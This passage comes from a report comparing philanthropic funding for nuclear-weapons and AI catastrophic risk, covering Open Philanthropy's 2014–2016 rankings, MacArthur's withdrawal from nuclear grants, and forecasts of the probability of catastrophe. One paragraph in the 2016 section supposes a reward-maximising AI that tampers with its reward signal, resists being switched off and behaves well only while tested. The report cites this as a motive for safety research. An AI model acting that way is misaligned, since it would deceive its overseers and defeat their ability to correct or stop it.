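The same is true of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative helped Serbia return poorly secured nuclear material to Russia, and its president told the reviewers that this led to a federal programme that spent billions on similar projects. Staff also understood that the American government gave little support to the work that foundations mostly fund, such as policy research, graduate training, advocacy and unofficial talks between former officials.

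The disagreement is over whether public money makes private grants unnecessary or gives them a budget to influence, and the answer depends on the work. Large government budgets are a good reason for philanthropists not to fund guards and radiation detectors, but a weak reason not to fund independent criticism of nuclear policy.

The comparison of private money was more favourable to AI. Foundations gave $30 million a year to nuclear work, while AI safety groups spent $1.75 million in 2014, which made AI about seventeen times as neglected. An extra $1 million would have increased the nuclear total by about 3% and the AI total by 57%.

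### The rankings of 2015

In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) announced a longer list of priorities. Staff had sorted the risks into five tiers, with biosecurity alone at the top.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding, June 2014 | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Single-digit millions at most |
| Overall risk, March 2015 | Medium-high | High |
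| Openings for a new donor, March 2015 | Not many | Highly uncertain |
| Priority, March 2015 | Third tier | Second tier |
| Risk of the most extreme kind of catastrophe, next ranking | Medium | High |
| Status in 2016 | No programme | Major priority |

The second tier also included geomagnetic storms, bursts of solar activity that can damage power grids. Staff rated the danger from these storms as only medium-low, well below nuclear war, but saw relatively strong opportunities for a donor to reduce it. Nuclear weapons would have ranked above solar storms on danger alone, but staff saw too few opportunities for a donor to reduce nuclear risk, a criterion that combines neglectedness with tractability.

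After Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on AI risk, GiveWell was briefly unsure how neglected the field still was. Staff decided to watch where Musk's money went and look for gaps.

The next version of the ranking introduced a distinction that counted more heavily against nuclear weapons. In August 2015 Nick Beckstead had explained that a major reason for Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes was that a severe enough one might change civilisation's long-term course for the worse. Staff now rated each risk at two levels of severity. They thought an all-out nuclear war would quite likely reach the first, but found it hard to see how one could lead directly to the second, more extreme level. AI got a "high" on both. (The philosopher Toby Ord later put a similar ordering into numbers.)

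### The case for AI in 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause. He rated its importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability reasonable.

The importance rating depended on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident that he would still put it at 1% or more after even the most thorough investigation. These are probabilities of the technology arriving, not of a disaster. He expected AI's effects to be good on the whole, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very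 likely.

Karnofsky compared causes by expected value, which is how much an outcome matters multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years cut its value by a factor of ten, but he thought the stakes were more than ten times those of Open Philanthropy's American policy causes. This reasoning suited what the organisation called hits-based giving, which accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes.

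Karnofsky also concluded that AI was still neglected. Musk had turned to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. A few organisations worked on the risks, but they had little contact with mainstream machine learning, and academic researchers had little career incentive to join them.

His biggest reservation was tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and preparing for a technology nobody understood "could easily be futile". Few grants were ready to make, and Open Philanthropy normally preferred causes where it could start spending without much staff time.

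Conversations with researchers persuaded Karnofsky that some useful work could start at once. For example, some systems learn by maximising a reward signal. A capable enough system of this kind might find that it could tamper with the signal and resist being switched off, and it might behave well in testing because it hadn't yet had the chance to do either. Researchers didn't need to know when such systems would arrive to start looking for designs that avoid this. Even if the early research failed, it would train people who might be needed later. Karnofsky judged AI tractable enough to be worth funding, given its high scores on the other two criteria.

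Open Philanthropy counted the difficulty of funding policy research abroad against nuclear work but treated difficulty in AI as a reason for patience. It could defend this by saying that a long shot is worth taking only when the stakes are exceptional, and by then its staff thought the worst case for AI was worse than the worst case for nuclear weapons. When Karnofsky considered what other developments might deserve similar attention, he named pandemics and extreme climate change but not nuclear war. Open Philanthropy had left nuclear weapons off the list in 2014 because the field was crowded, and by 2016 its staff's view of the most extreme outcomes would probably have kept them off anyway.

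### Friends, advisers and a change of mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate had been "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. He described the shift at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Holden Karnofsky first heard the argument for AI risk in 2007, from people who later became part of the effective altruism movement. It fascinated him, but few people with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed they had good reasons not to. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of his objections was that future AI might work as a tool rather than as an agent with goals of its own.

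In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He came to think that most of their colleagues had no counterargument. Many were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. He expected researchers to ignore or mock Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no researchers making his tool argument. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong objections of the kind he had assumed.

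Karnofsky had close personal ties to the field. His housemate, Beckstead, had worked under Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* discloses that staff had talked informally with MIRI for years. In 2011 they had also spoken to one of its major donors, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The 10% forecast relied heavily on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom Karnofsky described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Steinhardt was also one of the two people who attended the Puerto Rico conference for Open Philanthropy. Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic.

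Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him, but called it a relatively minor factor. He also worried about being in an "echo chamber", so he and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they didn't know well, favouring likely critics, and got 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of these researchers hadn't thought much about the question, a few prominent likely sceptics declined to talk, and academics may be polite to someone about to fund their field.

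Acquaintance alone doesn't explain the giving, because Karnofsky had known these people for about eight years before Open Philanthropy made its first large commitment to AI, and had disagreed with them for much of that time. But most of the events that changed his mind came from the same circle. Bostrom wrote the book, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, organised the conference. Russell's endorsement was more independent, and it came before Open Philanthropy had funded any work in the field.

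The network probably had its largest effect on how thoroughly staff investigated each risk. They studied nuclear weapons through a round of interviews and a shallow review, while their inquiry into AI involved years of argument, a conference, a survey of the field by Daniel Dewey (another former Future of Humanity Institute researcher) and detailed discussions with technical advisers. An equally long inquiry into nuclear weapons might have led to the same ranking, but Open Philanthropy didn't do one.

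### Critics of the small circle

Critics take such ties as evidence that a few like-minded people created the field and then paid for its growth. Campos and Schiff discuss a 2023 article in which Lazar and Nelson called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which shaped most of the early ideas, had a background in technical AI research. The ties extended into industry. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind to Peter Thiel, an investor who was then MIRI's main donor and became DeepMind's first backer.

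The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt went furthest in tracing the money, publishing a map in late 2023 that linked organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to about half a billion dollars from effective altruist donors. On this reading, a few rich people paid for so many institutes, fellowships and campaigns that a fringe worry came to look like a broad consensus.

The map is useful evidence of concentration, which nobody seriously disputes. It is weaker evidence about motives or whether the donors were right, because a small group that had correctly spotted a neglected danger would have produced the same pattern of grants. Nuclear philanthropy also began with small circles, including the three people in Sally Lilienthal's living room, and Campos and Schiff themselves compare AI safety to the nuclear safety community as another elite-led effort. But the AI circle was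 more closely knit, and more of its members moved between the funder and the groups it funded.

Defenders also point out that Open Philanthropy published its reasoning, including its doubts, and invited people to challenge it. Few foundations do as much. Berger's hesitation, the worry about an echo chamber and the list of friends are all public.

That reply is only partly convincing, because readers couldn't check the most important evidence. The 10% forecast came from private conversations and an unpublished document on the main unsolved problems in AI. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't expect to persuade outsiders, who would need technical expertise or trusted advisers of their own. Published expert surveys gave similar results. In the survey he considered most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would match people in most professions by 2024. But he put more weight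 on his friends' analysis. The pace of AI progress since 2016 supports the forecast.

### Nuclear grants since the decision

Open Philanthropy later funded some nuclear research. It supported climate modelling by Alan Robock at Rutgers University and Brian Toon at the University of Colorado, whose earlier work with colleagues had led others to warn that a billion people could starve. The modelling was a good choice by the funder's own criteria, since the 2015 reviewers had noticed how little anyone had studied the human consequences of lost harvests. In 2022 Robock, Toon and their colleagues reported in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. Open Philanthropy also reports a much smaller grant, of $5,250, to a researcher studying how climate change might affect risks such as nuclear war.

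In NTI's *Meeting the Moment* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chief executive thanked Coefficient Giving as a funder. The money may not have been for nuclear work, because NTI also runs a large biosecurity programme and at least one earlier grant from Open Philanthropy was for biological risks. The chief executive didn't say what the money was for, so the thanks aren't evidence of renewed interest in nuclear weapons.

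The funder had still not started a nuclear programme by 2025. Its catastrophic risk programmes that year covered AI, biosecurity, forecasting and building up the field's workforce. Its website still carries the 2015 nuclear review, with a warning that some of the content may be outdated.

The warning is fair, now that MacArthur has stopped funding nuclear work and New START has expired. In 2025, private funders gave about 15 times as much to AI risk as to nuclear risk, almost the reverse of the 2014 ratio. Coefficient Giving can still defend its choice by arguing that AI is the more important risk, but it can no longer argue that nuclear philanthropy is more crowded.

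## The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear grantmaking, 2015 to 2023

Nuclear philanthropy is less crowded than it was in 2015, largely because the MacArthur Foundation left. MacArthur became the field's largest donor in 2016, and its exit is the best documented because it hired outside evaluators and published their reports. If stalled arms control drives donors away, the evidence should be clearest in MacArthur's case.

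### The Big Bet on bomb material

In 2015 MacArthur reorganised much of its giving around "Big Bets", large, time-limited programmes with transformative goals. Its nuclear work concentrated on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, one of which every bomb needs. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page, the number of warheads had fallen to nearly 16,000 since the Cold War, but countries hadn't cut their stocks of these materials to match, and what remained could fuel tens of thousands of additional weapons.

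The foundation wanted every country to stop producing this material and eliminate its stocks, under an agreement that governments would negotiate by 2030. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew et al., 2020) sets out the steps that were supposed to lead there. Grants would pay for policy research, talks between countries and training, so that officials would become better informed and keep talking to one another. By 2025 this would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", the treaties, agreements and habits of restraint that govern nuclear weapons and energy. A stable regime would then give governments openings to negotiate the agreement.

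MacArthur was spending about $17.5 million a year on the plan, which looked less far-fetched at the time than it does now. A series of nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016 led many countries to give up some or all of their weapons-usable material. But every warhead contains uranium or plutonium, so the goal, taken literally, required complete nuclear disarmament within fifteen years.

Donald Trump's election in 2016 made experts fear that the United States would abandon existing agreements. In September 2017 MacArthur's board endorsed a "pivot" that put more money into protecting them. The foundation also stopped funding work on India and Pakistan, the two countries that Open Philanthropy's interviewees had thought most likely to fight a nuclear war. It changed little else and kept the same expected outcomes.

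When the prospects for arms control got worse, MacArthur at first responded by spending more. Total nuclear philanthropy reached its recorded peak the following year.

### What the evaluators measured

The consulting firm ORS Impact had been evaluating the programme since late 2017. Its synthesis covered 228 grants, totalling $100.8 million, to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020.

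The evaluators gathered evidence for about a year, from May 2019. They interviewed grantees, government officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and other nuclear funders, and monitored data on nuclear material. Two other organisations helped them analyse how members of Congress talked about nuclear issues and acted on nuclear legislation. The evaluators then compared these sources and looked for explanations that several sources supported.

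This is a reasonable way to study diplomacy, where nobody can run an experiment, but it can't show precisely what the grants achieved. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to separate the effects of particular grants from everything else that was happening. Coverage was also uneven, because the foundation was still working out its plans for American weapons policy in March 2020, and the evaluators had to judge some of that work from a survey of grantees alone.

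They sorted gains into three kinds, using definitions from Liz Ruedy. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilising gain keeps the situation from getting worse, and a transformative gain improves it. Keeping American and Russian experts in contact while treaties collapse is palliative, or stabilising at best. Persuading Japan to get rid of its plutonium would be transformative.

### What they found

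Grantees had their clearest successes with individual countries. The evaluators linked the grantees' work to the closure of a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina and to federal money for research on converting American submarines to uranium unsuitable for bombs. They also said grantees had contributed to possible solutions for Japan's surplus plutonium and to plans for long-term storage in Finland.

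Progress on international agreements was much weaker. Grantees had worked on a proposed treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons and on a regional moratorium on highly enriched uranium in Latin America, but neither reached formal negotiations. The evaluators doubted that grantees were well placed to fix whatever was holding up the treaty.

The rest of the programme mainly eased problems without solving them. Grantees had supplied policy ideas to congressional staff and officials and helped governments stay in communication with one another. Meanwhile, the United States had withdrawn from three agreements: the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Russian missiles, and the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Gienapp and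 colleagues judged the nuclear regime considerably weaker than when the programme began.

The foundation had asked whether there was a "line of sight" to its goals, meaning whether progress so far showed a credible path to them. The evaluators saw no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless both outside conditions improved and the foundation changed its strategy. They saw no path to the 2030 agreement.

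This was probably the right answer, but the question was an odd test of the grants. After 2017 MacArthur put more money into slowing a decline, then judged the programme by whether the world was approaching a global agreement on nuclear material. The programme could have failed that test even if grantees had saved one of the three agreements, which would have been a remarkable return on $100 million.

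The timing of MacArthur's exit was also strange. Gienapp and colleagues explained that the 2025 target assumed Americans might elect a president sympathetic to arms control in 2020, who would then need a full term to repair the damage. Joe Biden won the election two months after they published in September 2020. MacArthur announced its exit in February 2021. Early that month, the United States and Russia extended New START, the treaty whose possible loss the evaluators had named as a danger, for five years.

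### Why MacArthur left the whole field

Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme, wrote that the foundation decided to leave after a long review of its strategy and conditions in the field. It could not see how to reach its goals within the Big Bet's time limit. They called the decision hard and said telling old colleagues and partners was extraordinarily difficult.

Their account explains why MacArthur ended the Big Bet, but not why it stopped funding nuclear work altogether. MacArthur had given $460 million to nuclear security over the three decades before the Big Bet, and it could have returned to that kind of grantmaking. The evaluators had also suggested useful next steps, such as supporting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, disposing of surplus uranium and plutonium, and helping to write rules for new types of reactor. In its summary of the findings, MacArthur warns that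 the evaluators did not assess the wider nuclear field, and calls any broader use of their conclusions a misuse.

Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has pointed to changes in the foundation's leadership. A new president was reviewing its priorities, its leaders and board knew less about nuclear weapons than before, and its lead nuclear grantmaker had left to run another foundation. By the middle of 2020, in Rohlfing's view, nobody was left at MacArthur to argue for the programme, and the foundation moved towards climate and social justice. Rohlfing said MacArthur had never explained why it dropped nuclear work instead of trying a different strategy.

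John Palfrey became MacArthur's president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had directed the foundation's nuclear programme, became president of Ploughshares in 2020.

Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a think tank MacArthur supported, objected to the test itself. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that large problems need constant management and that success in this field often consists of things that don't happen. He counted every year without a nuclear war as a success for the grants that helped prevent one. He added that homelessness, which MacArthur's new leaders were turning to, would persist too.

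This criticism of the goal is fair, but it would make a poor rule for choosing grants. If every peaceful year counts as evidence for nuclear philanthropy, wasted money can't count against it. A better test is whether specific grants made specific dangers less likely, and ORS Impact's country examples suggest that some did.

Krepon and Rohlfing also give some support to the idea that donors left because the subject had lost its novelty. Rohlfing thought knowledge of nuclear issues among MacArthur's leaders had declined along with public interest since the Cold War, and Krepon thought the foundation had grown tired of the subject. Both ran or helped found organisations that MacArthur had funded, and neither was present when the board made its decision. Boredom is also hard to reconcile with the board's increase in nuclear grants in 2017.

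That earlier decision helps in judging the tractability explanation. The foundation faced a worsening outlook for arms control in both 2017 and 2020, but it spent more the first time and left the field the second. Between the two decisions, the United States withdrew from three agreements and the evaluators reported their findings, but the foundation also changed presidents and lost its chief advocate for nuclear work. The poor results were a good reason to end the Big Bet, but the change of leadership better explains why nothing replaced it.

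All four of the MacArthur Foundation's original Big Bets had time limits, but the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned because of the review in late 2020, according to its final evaluation, which the foundation published in November 2024. The foundation's *New Work* page makes the exit look more routine by listing scheduled ends for all four: nuclear weapons in 2023, Nigeria in 2024, criminal justice in 2025 and climate in 2026.

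### The last $30 million

Most of the money in MacArthur's closing programme, which it called a capstone, went toward four aims. ORS Impact interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024 and rated progress on each aim on a rising scale of "no", "some", "mixed" and "good".

| Aim | Grants | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the field's main organisations going | $12.8M | 10 | Good |
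| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3M | 5 | Some |
| Reduce security risks as nuclear power expands | $3.1M | 5 | Some |

The "good" rating is generous. Nearly half of the ten main organisations had found some replacement funding, large or small, and the others had at least started looking. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple felt that their organisation or the whole field was in crisis.

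The foundation's departure also hurt the effort to bring in new people. Grantees adopted or maintained dozens of diversity policies, and some graduates of their programmes found jobs in the field. But a few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

Grantees studying deterrence, the theory that fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attack, had only about two years to produce results. They built a more varied network of scholars, but much of their research was unfinished. They were also working against the direction of American policy, which was moving away from arms control and towards a larger arsenal.

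The evaluators concluded that MacArthur had left at a "sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were rising and far less money was available to the organisations that remained. Staff said afterwards that a foundation planning to leave should settle the details of its exit at the start and communicate them clearly.

An exit of this size can itself make a field less tractable. Organisations spend more time raising money, lose their newest staff and become less attractive to the next donor. If a foundation looked at nuclear policy in 2024 and thought the field was in poor shape, MacArthur's decision was part of the reason.

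### Foundations that left before AI had money

Other foundations left nuclear grantmaking before MacArthur did. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, a major nuclear funder in the 1990s, split into several successor foundations in 2001. The Hewlett Foundation closed its nuclear programme in about 2015, and the Skoll Global Threats Fund shut down in 2017. By 2021, press reports also listed the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Compton Foundation and the John Merck Fund as having ended or reduced their nuclear giving, but those decisions are harder to date.

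AI risk can't have drawn away the earliest of these donors, because almost nobody was funding it in 2001. The field was still small in 2015 and 2017, and nothing suggests that Hewlett or Skoll left nuclear work to fund it.

The dates don't fit the arms control explanation especially well either. Hewlett left at about the time of the Iran deal, a diplomatic success that nuclear donors had worked towards for years. These departures were spread over two decades of good and bad news, so internal decisions at each foundation probably mattered more than any single setback. Because the field has so few large donors, a handful of such decisions can shrink it considerably.

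### MacArthur's money for AI

MacArthur later began funding AI on a larger scale. In 2025 it launched a programme on Native self-determination and a Big Bet called AI Opportunity, a year after launching a programme on local news. According to the foundation's *AI Opportunity* page, this Big Bet deals with AI's effects on the economy and the workforce, especially for young people in Chicago. It also supports community-led AI projects and nonprofits' use of AI.

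The foundation also joined Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's announcement, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The examples given for security, the priority that sounds closest to catastrophic risk, are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million of grants, limited to education, work and the arts.

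None of this is mainly AI risk funding. The closest grants are in a first batch worth $10 million, described in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The AI Now Institute received $2 million for work on national security and AI, and the think tank New America received $1 million, partly for international discussions of shared AI problems. The Brookings Institution's $2 million also covers ways to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's older technology programme also funds some work on AI, national security and geopolitics, according to its *Technology in the Public Interest* page. Some of this work could help prevent a catastrophe, but MacArthur doesn't present that as its purpose.

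MacArthur didn't move its nuclear money into AI risk. It stopped making new nuclear grants two years before its AI programme began, and most of its AI grants concern jobs, culture and public life. The foundation still has some interest in existential dangers. Its description of itself in an October 2025 announcement from the Omidyar Network included the "existential threats of climate change".

Humanity AI offers some support for the novelty explanation. Ten established foundations, including the former nuclear funders Ford and MacArthur, promised an average of $100 million a year for a technology that had only recently become part of most people's lives. That is nearly three times what all private donors were giving to nuclear risk. But none of the ten made AI catastrophe a priority. At least some should have if higher risk estimates or growing danger were enough to attract any large donor.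 Their choices fit better with the view that AI risk funding depends on a particular circle of donors.

### Arms control after MacArthur

Diplomacy did not recover soon after MacArthur left, so the case for leaving looks no weaker. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries have no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. The two governments reportedly had an informal understanding to avoid drastic changes for six months while they discussed a successor.

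Those six months passed without a deal. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the Russian newspaper that the two sides were not holding talks. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

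The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force. Under it, most countries have given up any claim to nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Its members meet periodically to review progress, and in 2020 ORS Impact thought these conferences offered MacArthur's grantees their best chance to influence the nuclear regime.

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and for the third review conference in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks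 on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

That may be too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, pointed out that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. The earlier disputes were over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East and a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation. Members still expressed support for the treaty in 2026. But they disagree about more than one paragraph on Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, described continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful nuclear technology.

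A more encouraging development came on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. China and the United States had not held a formal meeting on the subject since November 2023, and the United States had broken off its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

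The leaders announced no limits on weapons and no steps towards any. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that China had avoided committing to a three-way nuclear negotiation.

The table sets these events beside what nuclear donors did.

| Year | Arms control | Nuclear donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Iran deal reached; treaty review conference fails | MacArthur starts its Big Bet; Hewlett's programme ends at about this time |
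| 2017 | Experts fear American withdrawals | MacArthur puts more money into protecting agreements |
| 2018 | United States leaves the Iran deal | Total giving peaks at $83.7M |
| 2019 | Intermediate-range missile treaty ends | Giving falls by 40% |
| 2020 | United States leaves Open Skies | Giving falls by another third |
| 2021 | New START extended for five years | MacArthur announces its exit |
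| 2022 | Second review conference fails | MacArthur commits the last of its closing funds |
| 2025 | New START has about a year left | Carnegie and three partners announce a joint fund |
| 2026 | New START expires; third review conference fails; three-way dialogue announced | No former funder has announced a return |

The stalling of arms control fits the pattern of giving best from 2018 to 2020, when agreements ended and total giving fell by 60%, but it fits the other years poorly. MacArthur left just as New START was extended, while Carnegie and its partners created a new fund when the treaty was about to expire. Some donors seem to have taken bad news about arms control as a sign that their money was needed more, and others as a sign that it was less likely to succeed.

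Events have supported the evaluators' forecast that MacArthur would not get a stable nuclear regime by 2025. But that outcome doesn't show how much its grants helped, or how much additional grants would have helped. The Shenzhen dialogue may eventually show whether serious negotiations bring donors back, but it is only two weeks old and the three governments have not yet said what they will negotiate.

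## Published probability estimates for AI and nuclear catastrophe

MacArthur judged its nuclear grants by whether they were reaching their goals. Effective altruist donors usually start by asking how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, and forecasters have published many estimates they can use. In most of these estimates, AI is a greater threat to humanity's survival than nuclear weapons. It is much less clear from them which is more likely to cause a global catastrophe short of extinction.

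### One philosopher's odds

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of that. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists Ord's estimates for other dangers, including 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic, 1 in 1,000 for climate change, and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, which is about a hundredth of his figure for AI.

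Ord reached his estimates by weighing arguments, without a survey or a statistical model, and warned readers not to treat them as fully objective. For AI, he began with what seemed to be the expert view that there is about an even chance that machines able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive this century. His one in ten estimate for AI therefore implies roughly a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if they arrive. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with forecasts of extinction alone.

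In 2008, before Ord published his estimates, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked experts on catastrophic risk to estimate both dangers. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction. For superintelligent AI, both figures were 5%. The experts thus rated AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, though half as likely to kill a billion people.

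### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The fullest comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, including specialists in AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers later merged the teams for a second round of debate. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way. They typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

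The organisers could not easily reward accuracy, because nobody will know the answer to a question about 2100 for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), three of the researchers behind the project, had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. For dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best earned more. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

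Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the best scorers were less worried about extinction. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may be a poor measure of how well they understand AI.

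The organisers asked about global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts, with AI first and nuclear weapons second in each cell. "Experts" means about 30 AI specialists for the AI figures and 13 nuclear specialists for the nuclear ones. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

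| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01%, 0.5% | 0.73%, 1.83% | 2.13%, 4% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001%, 0.001% | 0.03%, 0.01% | 0.38%, 0.074% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 0.35%, 1% | 5%, 3.4% | 12%, 8% |
| Experts, extinction | 0.02%, 0.02% | 1.1%, 0.12% | 3%, 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Hadshar describes the second gap as roughly an order of magnitude, which somewhat overstates it. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, but by a much smaller margin for catastrophe than for extinction.

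The comparison also depends on the date. For 2030, neither group gave AI a higher probability than nuclear weapons of causing either outcome. In 2022, a donor who cared mainly about the next eight years would have found more support in these estimates for work on nuclear risk than for work on AI risk.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of debate, neither side had persuaded the other much. This may be because the debate was not very good. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply, and another doubted that comment threads were adequate for the debate.

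The institute later ran another study with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, discuss the results with the institute's research director. The concerned group started at about 25% for an AI disaster by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they understood each other's arguments but had barely converged. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the concerned group gave a 40% chance of an AI disaster over the next thousand years and the sceptics 30%.

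### Nuclear winter and the chance of extinction

Superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear weapons for extinction but below them for catastrophe because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to wipe out humanity. Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would end in extinction. For superforecasters, it is 18% for AI (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and under 2% for nuclear weapons (0.074 ÷ 4). For experts, it is 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons.

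The estimate for nuclear extinction depends heavily on nuclear winter, because blast and radiation alone would leave many people alive. Superforecasters' and nuclear experts' probability estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the likelihood of war divided the groups less than the question of what a nuclear winter would do.

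Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The doubters said that nobody has tested the climate models and that smoke from volcanoes may be a poor guide to smoke from burning cities. The results also depend on how many weapons explode, where and in which season. Even after a severe winter, people might survive in the Southern Hemisphere, on remote islands or in the Arctic. One team noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, but said it couldn't tell whether their campaigning had shaped the models or the models had led them to campaign.

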